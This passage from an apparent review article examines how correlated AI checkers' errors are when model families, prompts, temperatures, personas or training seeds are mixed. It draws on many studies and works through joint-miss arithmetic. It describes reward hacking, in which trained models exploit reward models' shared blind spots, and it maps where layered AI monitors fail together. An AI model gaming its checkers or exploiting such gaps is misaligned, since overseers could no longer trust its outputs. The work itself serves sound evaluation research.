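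Song planted the errors, so the copies were not reviewing errors of their own, and the experiment could not show whether they are more lenient towards their own mistakes. The records are also weak. Song excluded one set of sessions of doubtful origin, and the copies' original outputs no longer exist.

### Nine checkers, about two votes

Checkers in a panel may all miss the same errors. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues at the AI company Cohere popularised mixing model families to reduce this risk in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). They replaced a single large judge with a panel of smaller models from separate families. Across six datasets, the panel judged answers better than the large model, favoured its own members' outputs less and cost less than a seventh as much.

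Reducing favouritism is a good reason to mix families. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four families it tested preferred answers from their own family. But even if these biases cancel out in a mixed panel, its members can still share errors unrelated to who wrote the answer.

Kohli measured this remaining overlap with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

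The nine models provided 2.18 effective votes, and their majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs. To estimate how well independent checkers would do, Kohli recorded how often each model confused one label with another, separately for pairs on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. Kohli then used these rates to simulate each model's vote independently of the others. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time.

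Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, in which a judge picks the better of two answers.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single model | Predicted for independent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

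Unanimous verdicts were much less reliable than they would be if the models were independent. All nine models gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI pairs, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong, compared with the roughly 0.02% Kohli estimates for independent models. Unanimous labels were still more accurate than majority labels on the other pairs, of which only 63.1% were right. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses the same problem for factual claims by identifying approvals that may be shared errors and checking those against evidence.

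### Changing the prompts or removing relatives

The overlap hardly changed when Kohli altered the procedure. Rewording the prompt gave 2.17 effective votes, reversing the order of the labels gave 2.15, and raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 gave 2.17. Results were worse when the models were asked to reason in writing before answering, with 1.94 effective votes and 69.2% accuracy. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy.

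These changes show that the overlap doesn't depend on one particular prompt. But each change applied to all nine models at once, so the results don't show whether giving each checker a different prompt would make the panel more diverse.

Kohli also tested whether models from the same family were causing the overlap. The panel contained two models from OpenAI and two from Meta. Keeping only the more accurate model from each family left seven checkers, but the number of effective votes fell to 1.93, below the average of 2.09 for all possible panels of seven. By Kish's formula, the average correlation between the remaining models' errors rose from 0.39 to about 0.44.

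The two discarded models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, were less accurate than the other models in their families but made mistakes on more unusual items. Removing them left a panel of better models that failed on the same hard pairs. The test therefore does not isolate the effect of family, because it changed both the number of models from the same family and the quality of the panel's members.

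The correlation between errors was 0.44 for the two model pairs from the same family and averaged 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three pairs with the most correlated errors each combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lowest was 0.16, between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. A developer who chose a checker only because it came from another family could end up with a pair at either end of this range.

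### How far the nine-model result can be trusted

Many of the sentence pairs have no clear answer. Kohli drew a third of them from the pairs on which people disagreed most, and 36 of the 51 pairs that all nine models got wrong came from that third. In 22 of the 51, no label had the support of half the people. A model that chooses a label favoured by 40% of people over one favoured by 45% has not made a mistake in any ordinary sense.

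The models may also apply different criteria for the labels than the people who assigned them. When all nine were wrong, they chose "contradiction" about half the time, although it was the correct label for only 16.5% of pairs. This could reflect a shared misreading of the sentences, or just a looser criterion for contradiction.

Results from newer models support the suspicion that the labels limit the measured accuracy. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave the same kind of MNLI test to 32 models from ten developers, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3. Individual models agreed with the human majority on 59.7% to 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 64.4% to 71.8% for Kohli's older panel. If these disagreements were mainly misreadings, much more capable models should have fewer of them.

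Ambiguity can't explain all of the correlation between the models' errors, however. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli's panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. On the full set, simulated panels of people had about twice as many effective votes as the models. The models' errors were also slightly more correlated on RewardBench, where the correct choice is more clearly defined, than on MNLI.

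The comparison with the best single model also favors that model, because Kohli could identify it only after marking the answers. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench, so a developer without an answer key would not know which to pick. On MNLI, the nine models' average accuracy was 67.5%, so the panel did 4.5 points better than a randomly chosen model would on average.

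### A larger panel and a mixed one

Using more and newer models added little independence. On the same three language datasets, Li and colleagues found that their 32 models provided 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes. All 32 disagreed with the human majority on 38 of the 1,000 MNLI pairs. If their errors were independent, we would expect less than one such pair.

Li and colleagues also tested family diversity by comparing random panels of nine models with panels of nine models from different families. They used a second measure of effective size, which compares the models' labels with the full spread of human labels instead of a single correct answer. On MNLI, both kinds of panel had an effective size of 3.38. On the other datasets, requiring different families raised the median effective size from 4.51 to 4.62 and from 4.47 to 4.58.

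Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) at Amazon found a larger effect in *SynthAVE*, a study that used AI checkers to validate 12,726 artificially generated product listings in four languages. Each listing came with a claim, such as that a laptop stand is silver, and the checkers classified the claim as supported by the text, contradicted by it or left open. The 21 checkers were seven models, each from a different family and each run with three different prompts.

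The average correlation between checkers' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The 21 checkers were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but their majority vote matched the reference labels 95.0% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single checker.

Scarinci and colleagues also compared smaller panels. A single checker averaged 88.0%, one model with three prompts reached 89.9%, and three models with one prompt each reached 91.8%. For a fixed number of checkers, adding families therefore helped more than adding prompts. Extra prompts still helped a mixed panel, as seven models reached 93.2% with one prompt each and 95.2% with three.

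However, the reference labels favour the panel. Scarinci and colleagues accepted the generator's intended label without human review whenever the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened for 88.9% of the listings. If that label was wrong, the panel still counted as right, and any checker that had correctly dissented counted as wrong.

An expert reviewed 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12. From this, Scarinci and colleagues estimate that about 2.1% of all the reference labels are wrong. If the best single checker was right on most of the mislabeled listings, correcting the labels would erase the panel's lead over it. Because of these hidden errors, the true overlap between checkers may also be greater than the study found.

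Unanimous verdicts held up much better than in Kohli's test. The expert reviewed 100 labels on which all 21 checkers agreed and overturned none. Checking whether a text mentions a colour is less ambiguous than judging what a sentence implies, and these verdicts also matched the generator's intended label, which is further evidence that they were right. A sample of 100 cannot rule out a small error rate, though. If 3% of such labels were wrong, about one sample in twenty would still contain no errors.

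### Better than a copy, but far from independent

The two studies use "same family" for different things, so they may not disagree about whether family matters, even though changing family lowers the correlation by 0.19 in one and by only 0.05 in the other. Kohli's same-family pairs were different models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In *SynthAVE*, each family had only one model, so its same-family pairs were copies of that model with different prompts.

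The results are consistent with errors overlapping most between copies of the same model, somewhat less between siblings, and slightly less still between models from different families. This order is only approximate because the tasks differ. For each correlation, the table uses the joint miss formula given earlier to show how often two checkers in a chain would both miss a wrong output if each misses 10% of them.

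| Relation between the two checkers | Correlation (phi) | Wrong outputs that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| Copies with different prompts (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Different models from one family (Kohli) | 0.44 | 5.0% |
| Different families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Different families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| Independent checkers | 0 | 1.0% |

According to the *SynthAVE* figures, replacing a copy with another family's model lowers the joint miss rate from 5.8% to 4.1%, only about a third of the way to the 1% that independence would give. Lu and colleagues measured the improvement over self-checking, and Kohli measured the remaining gap to independence.

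Lu and colleagues asked whether a checker accepts the errors of the model that wrote the answer, while Kohli and Scarinci and colleagues asked whether two checkers make the same errors when judging the same item. Both questions matter in a layered evaluation, because an outside checker may avoid the answering model's blind spot and still share another with the next checker in the chain.

### Accuracy against difference

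A developer often has to choose between a strong checker that resembles the first one and a weaker checker that differs from it. The joint miss formula shows how large the difference has to be. Suppose the first level misses 5% of wrong outputs. A copy at the second level also misses 5%, and its errors have a correlation of 0.6 with those of the first. The share of wrong outputs that passes both levels is:

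0.05 × 0.05 + 0.6 × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.031, or 3.1%

A different checker misses 15%, three times as many, but has a correlation of only 0.1 with the first. Now the share is:

0.05 × 0.15 + 0.1 × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.15 × 0.85) = 0.015, or 1.5%

The weaker checker halves joint misses. It catches 69% of the errors that the first level let through, while the copy catches 38%. If the correlation stayed at 0.1, the weaker checker would keep its advantage until it missed about 40% of wrong outputs.

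But a correlation of 0.1 is optimistic, since every pair in Kohli's panel had a higher one. At the correlations the two studies measured, a different checker beats a similar one only if its miss rate is at most slightly higher. The next table again uses a 5% miss rate for both the first level and the similar checker.

| Source of the correlations | Similar checker | Different checker | Different checker loses its advantage when it misses |
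|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.6 | 0.1 | about 40% |
| *SynthAVE*, copy against another family | 0.53 | 0.34 | about 10% |
| Kohli, sibling against another family | 0.44 | 0.39 | about 6% |

These limits are rough because the measured correlations include errors on correct items as well as false acceptances, and because a checker's correlation with the first level would probably change with its miss rate. But the limits show why a weak outside model, like the smallest reviewer in Song's experiment, may add nothing.

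Studies of real panels give mixed guidance. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models and searched for better panels by replacing up to two members. On all three language datasets and a fourth about offensive comments, replacing strong models with weaker ones could raise both the panel's accuracy and its effective size. On SNLI, for example, replacing the models ranked first and fourth with those ranked 30th and last raised the five-model panel's accuracy by 0.25 percentage points.

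The panels with the largest effective size gained only 0.1 to 1.1 points in accuracy. Li and colleagues also evaluated the panels on the same items they had used to choose them, so some of the thousands of candidates would look better by luck. The result shows that the most accurate models don't necessarily form the most accurate panel, but it doesn't show that a developer could reliably find the better panel in advance.

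In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) found that review panels benefited more from strong models than from varied ones. Six open-weight models reviewed 492 database queries that the same models had written, and a panel accepted a query only if every member approved it. Panels with the two strongest models often performed best, even though both models came from OpenAI. Panels with weaker members tended to perform worst.

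### The cost of false alarms

Checkers from different model families catch more wrong outputs because their errors overlap less, but for the same reason they also block more correct ones. A second checker adds no false alarms if it rejects the same correct outputs as the first, whereas most of its false alarms are new if the two checkers' errors are independent.

Replacing the copy with a different checker can block many more correct outputs than it stops wrong ones. Suppose that in the earlier example 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and each checker rejects correct outputs as often as it misses wrong ones, with the same correlations. In addition to the correct outputs the first level blocks, the copy blocks about 17 and the different checker about 121. The number of wrong outputs that get through is 3.1 with the copy and 1.5 with the different checker. The different checker therefore blocks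 about 104 more correct outputs to stop between one and two more wrong ones, or about 66 correct outputs for each wrong one.

That trade-off may be worthwhile if a wrong output could cause serious harm and a person can quickly clear the false alarms. It gets worse as errors become rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, there would be more than 700 false alarms for each additional wrong output stopped.

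Ullah and Serwadda observed this trade-off. Some single models approved nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Panels of four or five models approved far fewer wrong queries, but also fewer correct ones. Ullah and Serwadda recommend small panels of strong models, tested on outputs from the model the panel will review.

False alarms matter less if the solver can try again, as in the system that verifier gain describes. Rejecting a correct answer then just means another attempt, and for a given solver, the share of accepted answers that are right depends only on how much more likely the checker is to accept a right answer than a wrong one. A strict outside checker therefore works better in that system than in one where every rejection goes to a person.

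## Do different prompts, sampling settings or training runs help?

A developer may want to use one model at every level, for instance because no outside model is nearly as accurate. The checkers can still differ in temperature, instructions or training. Changing the temperature or instructions does little to stop copies from making the same errors. Separate training runs help more, especially if they start from pretraining, but the resulting models still share some errors.

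The table orders the options by how much of the model they change. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. A random seed is a number that sets the random parts of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

| Change | What differs between the checkers | What they still have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | How often a less probable word comes up | Weights and instructions |
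| Wording | The instructions | Weights |
| Persona or role | The instructions, and often how strict the checker is | Weights |
| Fine-tuning seed | The adjustments made after pretraining | Base model and fine-tuning examples |
| Pretraining seed | All the weights | Design, type of text and usually the fine-tuning examples |
| Training for different errors | The examples each checker learns from, or what earns a reward | Usually the base model |

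### Temperature

Raising the temperature can help one copy of a model avoid another copy's error only if the model gives the right verdict some probability. For example, a model that answers only "correct" or "incorrect" and approves a certain wrong output 90% of the time at a temperature of 1 would approve it 75% of the time at a temperature of 2. The approval rate keeps falling as the temperature rises but stays above 50%, so a large panel of copies deciding by majority vote would approve the output at any temperature.

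A chain of two copies does benefit, because the chance that both approve the output falls from 81% to 56%. But the chain also rejects more correct outputs. If the model approves a correct output 90% of the time at the lower temperature, the chain rejects it 19% of the time at that temperature and 44% of the time at the higher one. The 50% limit does not strictly apply to a model that reasons in writing first, since one different word early on can lead to a different argument.

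*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) reports a test in which a Llama model judged whether pairs of questions meant the same thing. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 made the errors of repeated runs less correlated. Taking the majority answer of five runs raised accuracy by 2.57 percentage points at the high temperature but lowered it by 0.06 points at the low one. However, single answers were less accurate at the high temperature, so voting may only have made up for accuracy lost to the extra randomness. In the Fermi estimates, too, a higher temperature spread the answers out but barely changed the team's error.

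### Wording and roles

New instructions can help when the old ones were ambiguous, or when the model can recognise a flaw but wasn't checking for it. They can't supply knowledge the model lacks, and they may not change a verdict it gives with confidence.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by one judge model. When asked a different question about the same items, the model gave the same wrong answer on all 84. Confident errors are the most likely to recur, so this sample exaggerates how often rewording fails to correct an error. Some of the errors may come from the items or their labels. In a similar sample of another judge's errors, three language models repeated the wrong answer in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected.

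Giving a checker a persona may change how strict it is without changing which errors it can detect. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small judges with six personas. A lenient persona lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 10.2%, because the model began to accept wrong solutions that had plausible reasoning. A strict persona lowered the accuracy of Phi-4-mini by 11.9%, because it began to change verdicts that had been right. The personas hardly affected the best judges. Qwen3-14B's accuracy, for example, varied by only 0.08% across the six.

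A judge can be equally accurate under every persona and still make different errors under each. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) found that personas change which multiple-choice questions a model answers correctly, and that they affected a Llama model with 1 billion weights more than one with 8 billion. Personas therefore create some variety in errors, but apparently mostly in weak models.

Telling a model to act as an expert can also introduce new errors. According to *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), personas gave answers more expert depth, but all eight models tested followed instructions less well. Four judge models from different families also each rated one of the eight models' answers as containing more invented material. A copy told to act as an experienced accountant might therefore raise more objections, some of them baseless.

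A persona is also a poor substitute for a person's background. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) cites a study by Hu and Collier in which the details in a persona explained only a small share of the variation in subjective judgements. Persona prompts shifted models' answers only modestly.

### A test on 224 programming problems

The most thorough comparison of prompts and models examines the programs models write rather than their verdicts. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 contest-style problems that were neither trivial nor too hard for most models. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3.2 and several small open-weight models, but none of the leading models of 2026.

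Each model wrote programs in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust in response to three styles of prompt: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Five attempts at each combination produced 900 programs per problem. Nogueira and colleagues discarded the 41% that failed any of three basic tests. They had prepared ten ordinary tests and an average of 21 edge cases for each problem. Edge cases are inputs at the limits of what the problem allows, such as the largest permitted input.

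Prompt style had little effect on how similar the programs were. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, pairs of C++ programs averaged 0.76 if they came from the same model and 0.55 if they came from different models. Using the same style of prompt raised similarity by only 0.02 to 0.03, even though one style asked for something unusual.

To find out how much voting helps, Nogueira and colleagues combined three or five programs and took the majority result on each test. A program, or a group of programs voting together, counts as reliable on a problem if it passes every test. They then calculated redundancy effectiveness, the share of the possible benefit that voting actually delivers:

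redundancy effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of the members) / (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of the members)

For example, three programs might each fail one of ten tests, so none passes all ten alone. If their failures were independent, the majority would pass any given test 97.2% of the time and all ten tests about 75% of the time. The possible gain is therefore about 75 percentage points. If two of the programs fail the same test, the majority fails it too and the group gains nothing. If voting produced a fully correct result in 33% of such groups, redundancy effectiveness would be 0.33 / 0.75 = 0.44.

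Nogueira and colleagues found the same figure for groups of five. The next table shows how it depended on the choice of programs.

| Programs in the group | Groups of three | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| From one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From several models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| In one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In several languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| From one style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From several styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

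Mixing models had by far the largest effect, mixing languages had a smaller one, and mixing prompts had almost none. Groups from a single model got only about a quarter of the possible benefit from voting, even though they could contain different languages and prompts.

The benefit was small in absolute terms, with average reliability rising from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. Only about two thirds of the retained programs passed their full test suites, so these reliability figures appear to leave out the edge cases.

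A less effective group can still be more reliable. Groups of five from one model had an average reliability of 0.94, compared with 0.91 for mixed groups, because strong models had more programs left after the basic tests and so supplied more of the single-model groups. The most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS-120B, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS-120B alone reached 0.98. As with estimates and reviews of database queries, choosing the best model mattered at least as much as combining several.

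Shared training also cannot explain all of the missing benefit. The calculation for independent failures treats every test as equally hard, but Eckhardt and Lee showed that even unrelated programs would tend to fail the hardest tests together.

The missile-defence programs that Ron and colleagues collected also suggest that changing the programming language does little to prevent shared failures. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made a geometric mistake that carries over easily from Python to Rust. They used the circle that passes through three points where the task needed the smallest circle that contains them.

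Different failures can also have a common cause. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different ways, but most made the same underlying mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged in it. A developer who looked only at which tests failed would overestimate how diverse these programs were.

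### Edge cases and stronger models

Programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases, but the measure that Nogueira and colleagues used, a z-score, exaggerates the increase. If two programs independently fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, they share F₁F₂ / T failures on average. The z-score is the number of shared failures above this average, divided by its standard deviation. It averaged 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases.

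The z-score depends on the number of tests as well as the overlap. Rearranging the formula gives:

z = φ × √(T − 1)

With ten ordinary tests, a z-score of 2.04 corresponds to a phi of about 0.68. With 21 edge cases, the same phi would give a z-score of about 3.0, so the larger number of tests could account for more than two thirds of the increase. The score of 3.39 corresponds to a phi of about 0.77. These conversions are rough because the number of edge cases differed between problems and the three basic tests may have reduced the number of ordinary ones.

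The advantage of mixing models seems to be larger on edge cases than on ordinary tests. The z-score was higher for programs from the same model than for programs from different models, by 0.36 on ordinary tests and 0.78 on edge cases. The difference in phi rises from about 0.12 to 0.18.

Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest z-score, 0.80, while two weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, had a z-score of 2.40. This finding seems to contradict the two 2025 studies in which more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

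The z-score could produce this pattern by itself because, like phi, it cannot be high when one program fails far more tests than the other. If two programs fail the same five of ten tests, the z-score is 3. If one fails five tests and the other fails just one of those five, the z-score is only 1. A strong model's faulty programs probably fail fewer tests, so their z-scores with weaker models' programs will tend to be low even when the weaker models' programs fail all the same tests. GPT-OSS-120B was much stronger than Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 80.0% of its retained programs fully correct compared with 44.6%.

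This limit does not affect two strong models that fail equally few tests. There may also be a real difference, since the manual inspection found that the strongest models avoided a common fault, which was using a method too slow for large inputs. Dividing phi by the highest value the failure rates allow, or comparing only programs with equal numbers of failures, would separate the two explanations.

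The pair with the lowest z-score also had the highest redundancy effectiveness, 0.69 in groups of five. That doesn't settle the question, because two fully correct programs outvote a third whether or not the models' errors overlap. The 2025 studies measured how similar models' answers to whole questions are after accounting for accuracy, whereas the z-score compares which tests two programs for the same problem fail. These two kinds of overlap don't have to rise and fall together, so both results could be right.

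### Separate fine-tuning and pretraining runs

Training a checker again changes its weights, which no prompt can do. The classic experiments use reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer. A model trained to score highly with a reward model often learns to give answers that the reward model overrates, which is called overoptimisation or reward hacking. If several reward models overrate different answers, combining them should make it harder for the trained model to find answers that score too highly.

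In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models from the same pretrained model on the same data, changing only the fine-tuning seed. A much larger reward model replaced human judgement. In one test, another model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and the five reward models picked the best. Using the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty when the scores disagreed, prevented overoptimisation entirely. When the training labels contained 25% errors, combining the models improved the final result by up to about 75% over a single reward model.

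That success depends partly on the artificial set-up. The larger model defined what counted as a good answer, so the experiment couldn't reveal any error that model shared with the five smaller ones. When Coste and colleagues used the scores for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, they also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether differences from pretraining matter more than differences from fine-tuning. They pretrained five models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights. The five differed only in the seed, which set their starting weights and the sample of text they learned from. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per size and task.

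All 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often scored different answers highest. When two of the largest models scored the same 64 summaries, their top choice matched 43% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 26% if they came from different runs. Random picks would match 1.6% of the time.

Reward models also gave higher scores to summaries picked by a model from the same pretraining run. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score rose by 2.21 points on its own scale. On average, 89% of this rise also appeared in the scores of reward models from the same pretraining run, compared with 76% for those from other runs. A second checker from the same pretraining run would therefore have accepted more of the first one's mistakes.

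The largest reward models chose one answer from 64 summaries or 32 replies in a conversation. The next table shows how often an even larger reward model preferred the chosen answer to an ordinary one.

| Answer chosen by | Summaries | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

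Changing the pretraining seed helped more than changing the fine-tuning seed, though the difference was small in conversation tasks. The larger reward model learned from the same human preferences as the others, so it may overrate the same answers. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used a judge that hadn't been trained on those preferences, they found more reward hacking.

A new pretraining seed can't remove an error that comes from the fine-tuning examples, and some errors remained in every pretraining run. After reinforcement learning with the five reward models, about half of the conversational replies were lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became short and vague when it was for factual accuracy. All five reward models favoured these changes. They had been trained on the same preferences, and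 apparently made the same mistakes on answers unlike any in that data.

### What later work on seeds adds

Later studies fit the view that the fine-tuning seed affects a model less than pretraining does. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models on the same instructions with three different seeds and measured biases in the models' judgement. Some seeds gave a bias near zero and others a much stronger one, but the average over the seeds closely followed the biases of the original fine-tuned model. A new fine-tuning run may therefore happen to weaken a particular bias, but the overall pattern tends to return.

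Models' internal workings show a similar order. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared how much attention different models give to each piece of a text. Agreement was 0.97 between a base model and its post-trained version, 0.82 between models that differed only in pretraining seed, and 0.76 between models with different developers, data and ways of splitting text. The figures are not strictly comparable because the comparison between seeds used longer texts. Models with similar attention also don't necessarily make the same mistakes.

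Combining checkers trained with different seeds has brought small gains. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), groups of such checkers, which assessed geometry solutions, scored 1.15 to 2.58 percentage points higher than their average member. The best simple group of three beat the best single checker by only 1.23 points. A learned method for combining nine checkers' assessments scored 52.3%, against 59.3% for the best single checker, partly because weak checkers diluted the combined result.

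### Training for different errors

Ordinary training can make a model's runs more alike. Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan (2026), in *Adapter Thickets*, trained four small models on mathematics with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. Each model's single answers became more accurate, but its errors became more correlated across runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation rose from 0.28 early in training to 0.46 at the end. The majority of its 160 answers was right 55.6% of the time before this training, 58.5% a quarter of the way through and 51.5% at the end.

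Williams and colleagues then divided the same training among several adapters, each of which learned from a different part of the data. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to the unchanged original model. The table compares 160 answers from one fully trained adapter with ten answers from each of sixteen adapters.

| Accuracy of the majority of 160 answers | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
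|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.3% | 63.8% | 69.5% | 55.6% |
| One adapter, all the data | 51.6% | 59.0% | 67.8% | 51.5% |
| Sixteen adapters, a sixteenth of the data each | 54.2% | 64.1% | 69.0% | 57.0% |

Much of this benefit comes from training each adapter less. A single adapter, stopped after about as many steps as each of the sixteen, did equally well on Qwen2.5 7B and was 0.6 to 2.0 points worse on the other models. Dividing the training mainly avoided the extra overlap that full training causes. It did not make the errors independent, or clearly less correlated than those of the original model.

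Specializing the adapters did not help either. Seven adapters, each trained on its own branch of mathematics, such as geometry or algebra, had almost exactly the same error correlation as adapters trained on a random division of the problems. This result does not support fine-tuning one model on different subjects as a way to produce specialists with different blind spots, though each adapter was trained on only 184 problems.

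*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) offers a theoretical reason to start from a model that gives varied answers. In a simplified setting, reinforcement learning makes the answers less and less varied if there is no penalty for moving away from the original model. With the penalty, the trained model keeps some variety but can't have more than the original had.

*Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works against common errors directly by dividing the penalty for wrong answers according to how often each one appears among a model's attempts. This maintained the variety of errors during training and improved performance on mathematics and code. However, the method varies errors within one model and is meant to produce a better solver, not a second checker with different weaknesses.

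*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to layered evaluation, because its models provide one another's rewards. When a model trains on its own majority answer, a confident mistake earns a reward and becomes more common. Tan and colleagues therefore combined several models' answers into one verdict, trained each model on a different set of questions, and used disagreement between the models to spot confident mistakes. Their method performed 6.2% better than the best method in which a single model rewards itself, and 3.6% worse than training with known correct answers.

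Varying the prompts, sampling settings or training runs can expose an error only if at least one judge dissents, because disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the judges make (*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, 2026). Judges from different model families would dissent more, but *Co-RL* (2026) still measured an error consistency of 0.38 to 0.42 between small models from different families before any joint training.

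A more direct method would be to train the second checker to reject wrong outputs that the first accepted. People, or some other reliable source, would have to identify those outputs. None of these studies tried this method, but in principle it could produce the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller described, where each checker is strong where the other is weak.

Such training should aim to reduce joint misses, since lowering the correlation between errors may achieve little. Gorbett and colleagues found that their probes' errors had an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation was also lower for different families (0.35 instead of 0.42), but the share was higher (8.9% instead of 8.4%). The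 share for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would gain far more by finding a pair with few joint misses than by lowering the average correlation.

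## Are human reviewers more independent than AI models?

Human errors overlap too, though probably less than those of AI models. In the closest comparison, people and AI coding agents wrote programs to the same specification, and a second program was much more likely to repeat the first one's failure if agents had written both than if people had. Two other comparisons, of people labelling sentences and people forecasting events, also favour people, but both are unfair to the models.

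### The case for duplicated checks

Engineers and administrators worked out the argument for duplicated checks long before AI. Downer (2009) recounts in *When Failure is an Option* that the mathematician John von Neumann showed in 1956 that a machine can be more reliable than its parts if several parts do the same job and the machine uses the majority result. The political scientist Martin Landau applied this idea to public administration in a 1969 article. He had been on an airliner that made an emergency landing with a faulty rudder, and the pilot could still steer the plane using its other features.

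Governments often cut overlapping offices to save money. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau objected that an organisation with the fewest possible parts could not detect its own errors. An office that runs only one plan has nothing to compare the result with.

The mathematical side of the argument depends on parts failing independently. If two such parts each have a 0.0001 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.00000001. Downer describes how aviation regulators rely on such calculations because nobody could run a test long enough to observe such a rare event.

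In 1986, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz published a similar analysis of how organisations choose projects. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, as in a chain of checkers. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough. Suppose each evaluator approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones.

| Arrangement | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
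|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 80% | 30% |
| Hierarchy of two, independent | 64% | 9% |
| Polyarchy of two, independent | 96% | 51% |
| Either arrangement, identical verdicts | 80% | 30% |

The hierarchy screens out more bad projects and the polyarchy keeps more good ones, but neither improves on a single evaluator if the two evaluators always agree. In the model, evaluators judge separately, and their chance of approving a project depends only on the project. The 9% figure also assumes that all bad projects are equally easy to spot. If evaluators approve half of them 10% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, the hierarchy accepts 13%, for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave for programs.

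Varied staff can make a bad project less likely to pass both evaluators if the projects that one wrongly approves look suspicious to the other. Part of the benefit may come from looking at different evidence rather than from thinking differently. Downer gives the example of navy navigators, who work out a ship's position from satellite data and again from landmarks. Similarly, an accountant who reviews a bridge has the budgets of earlier bridges, while a second copy of a model usually reads the same material as the first.

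### How duplicated checks go wrong

Shared training weakens the case that human reviewers are more independent than AI models. Downer notes that designers from similar professional cultures tend to produce similar designs when given a problem in similar terms. Two accountants who learned the same rules may overlook the same kind of fraud. Selection can make reviewers more alike, for instance if an organisation promotes those whose verdicts match their managers'.

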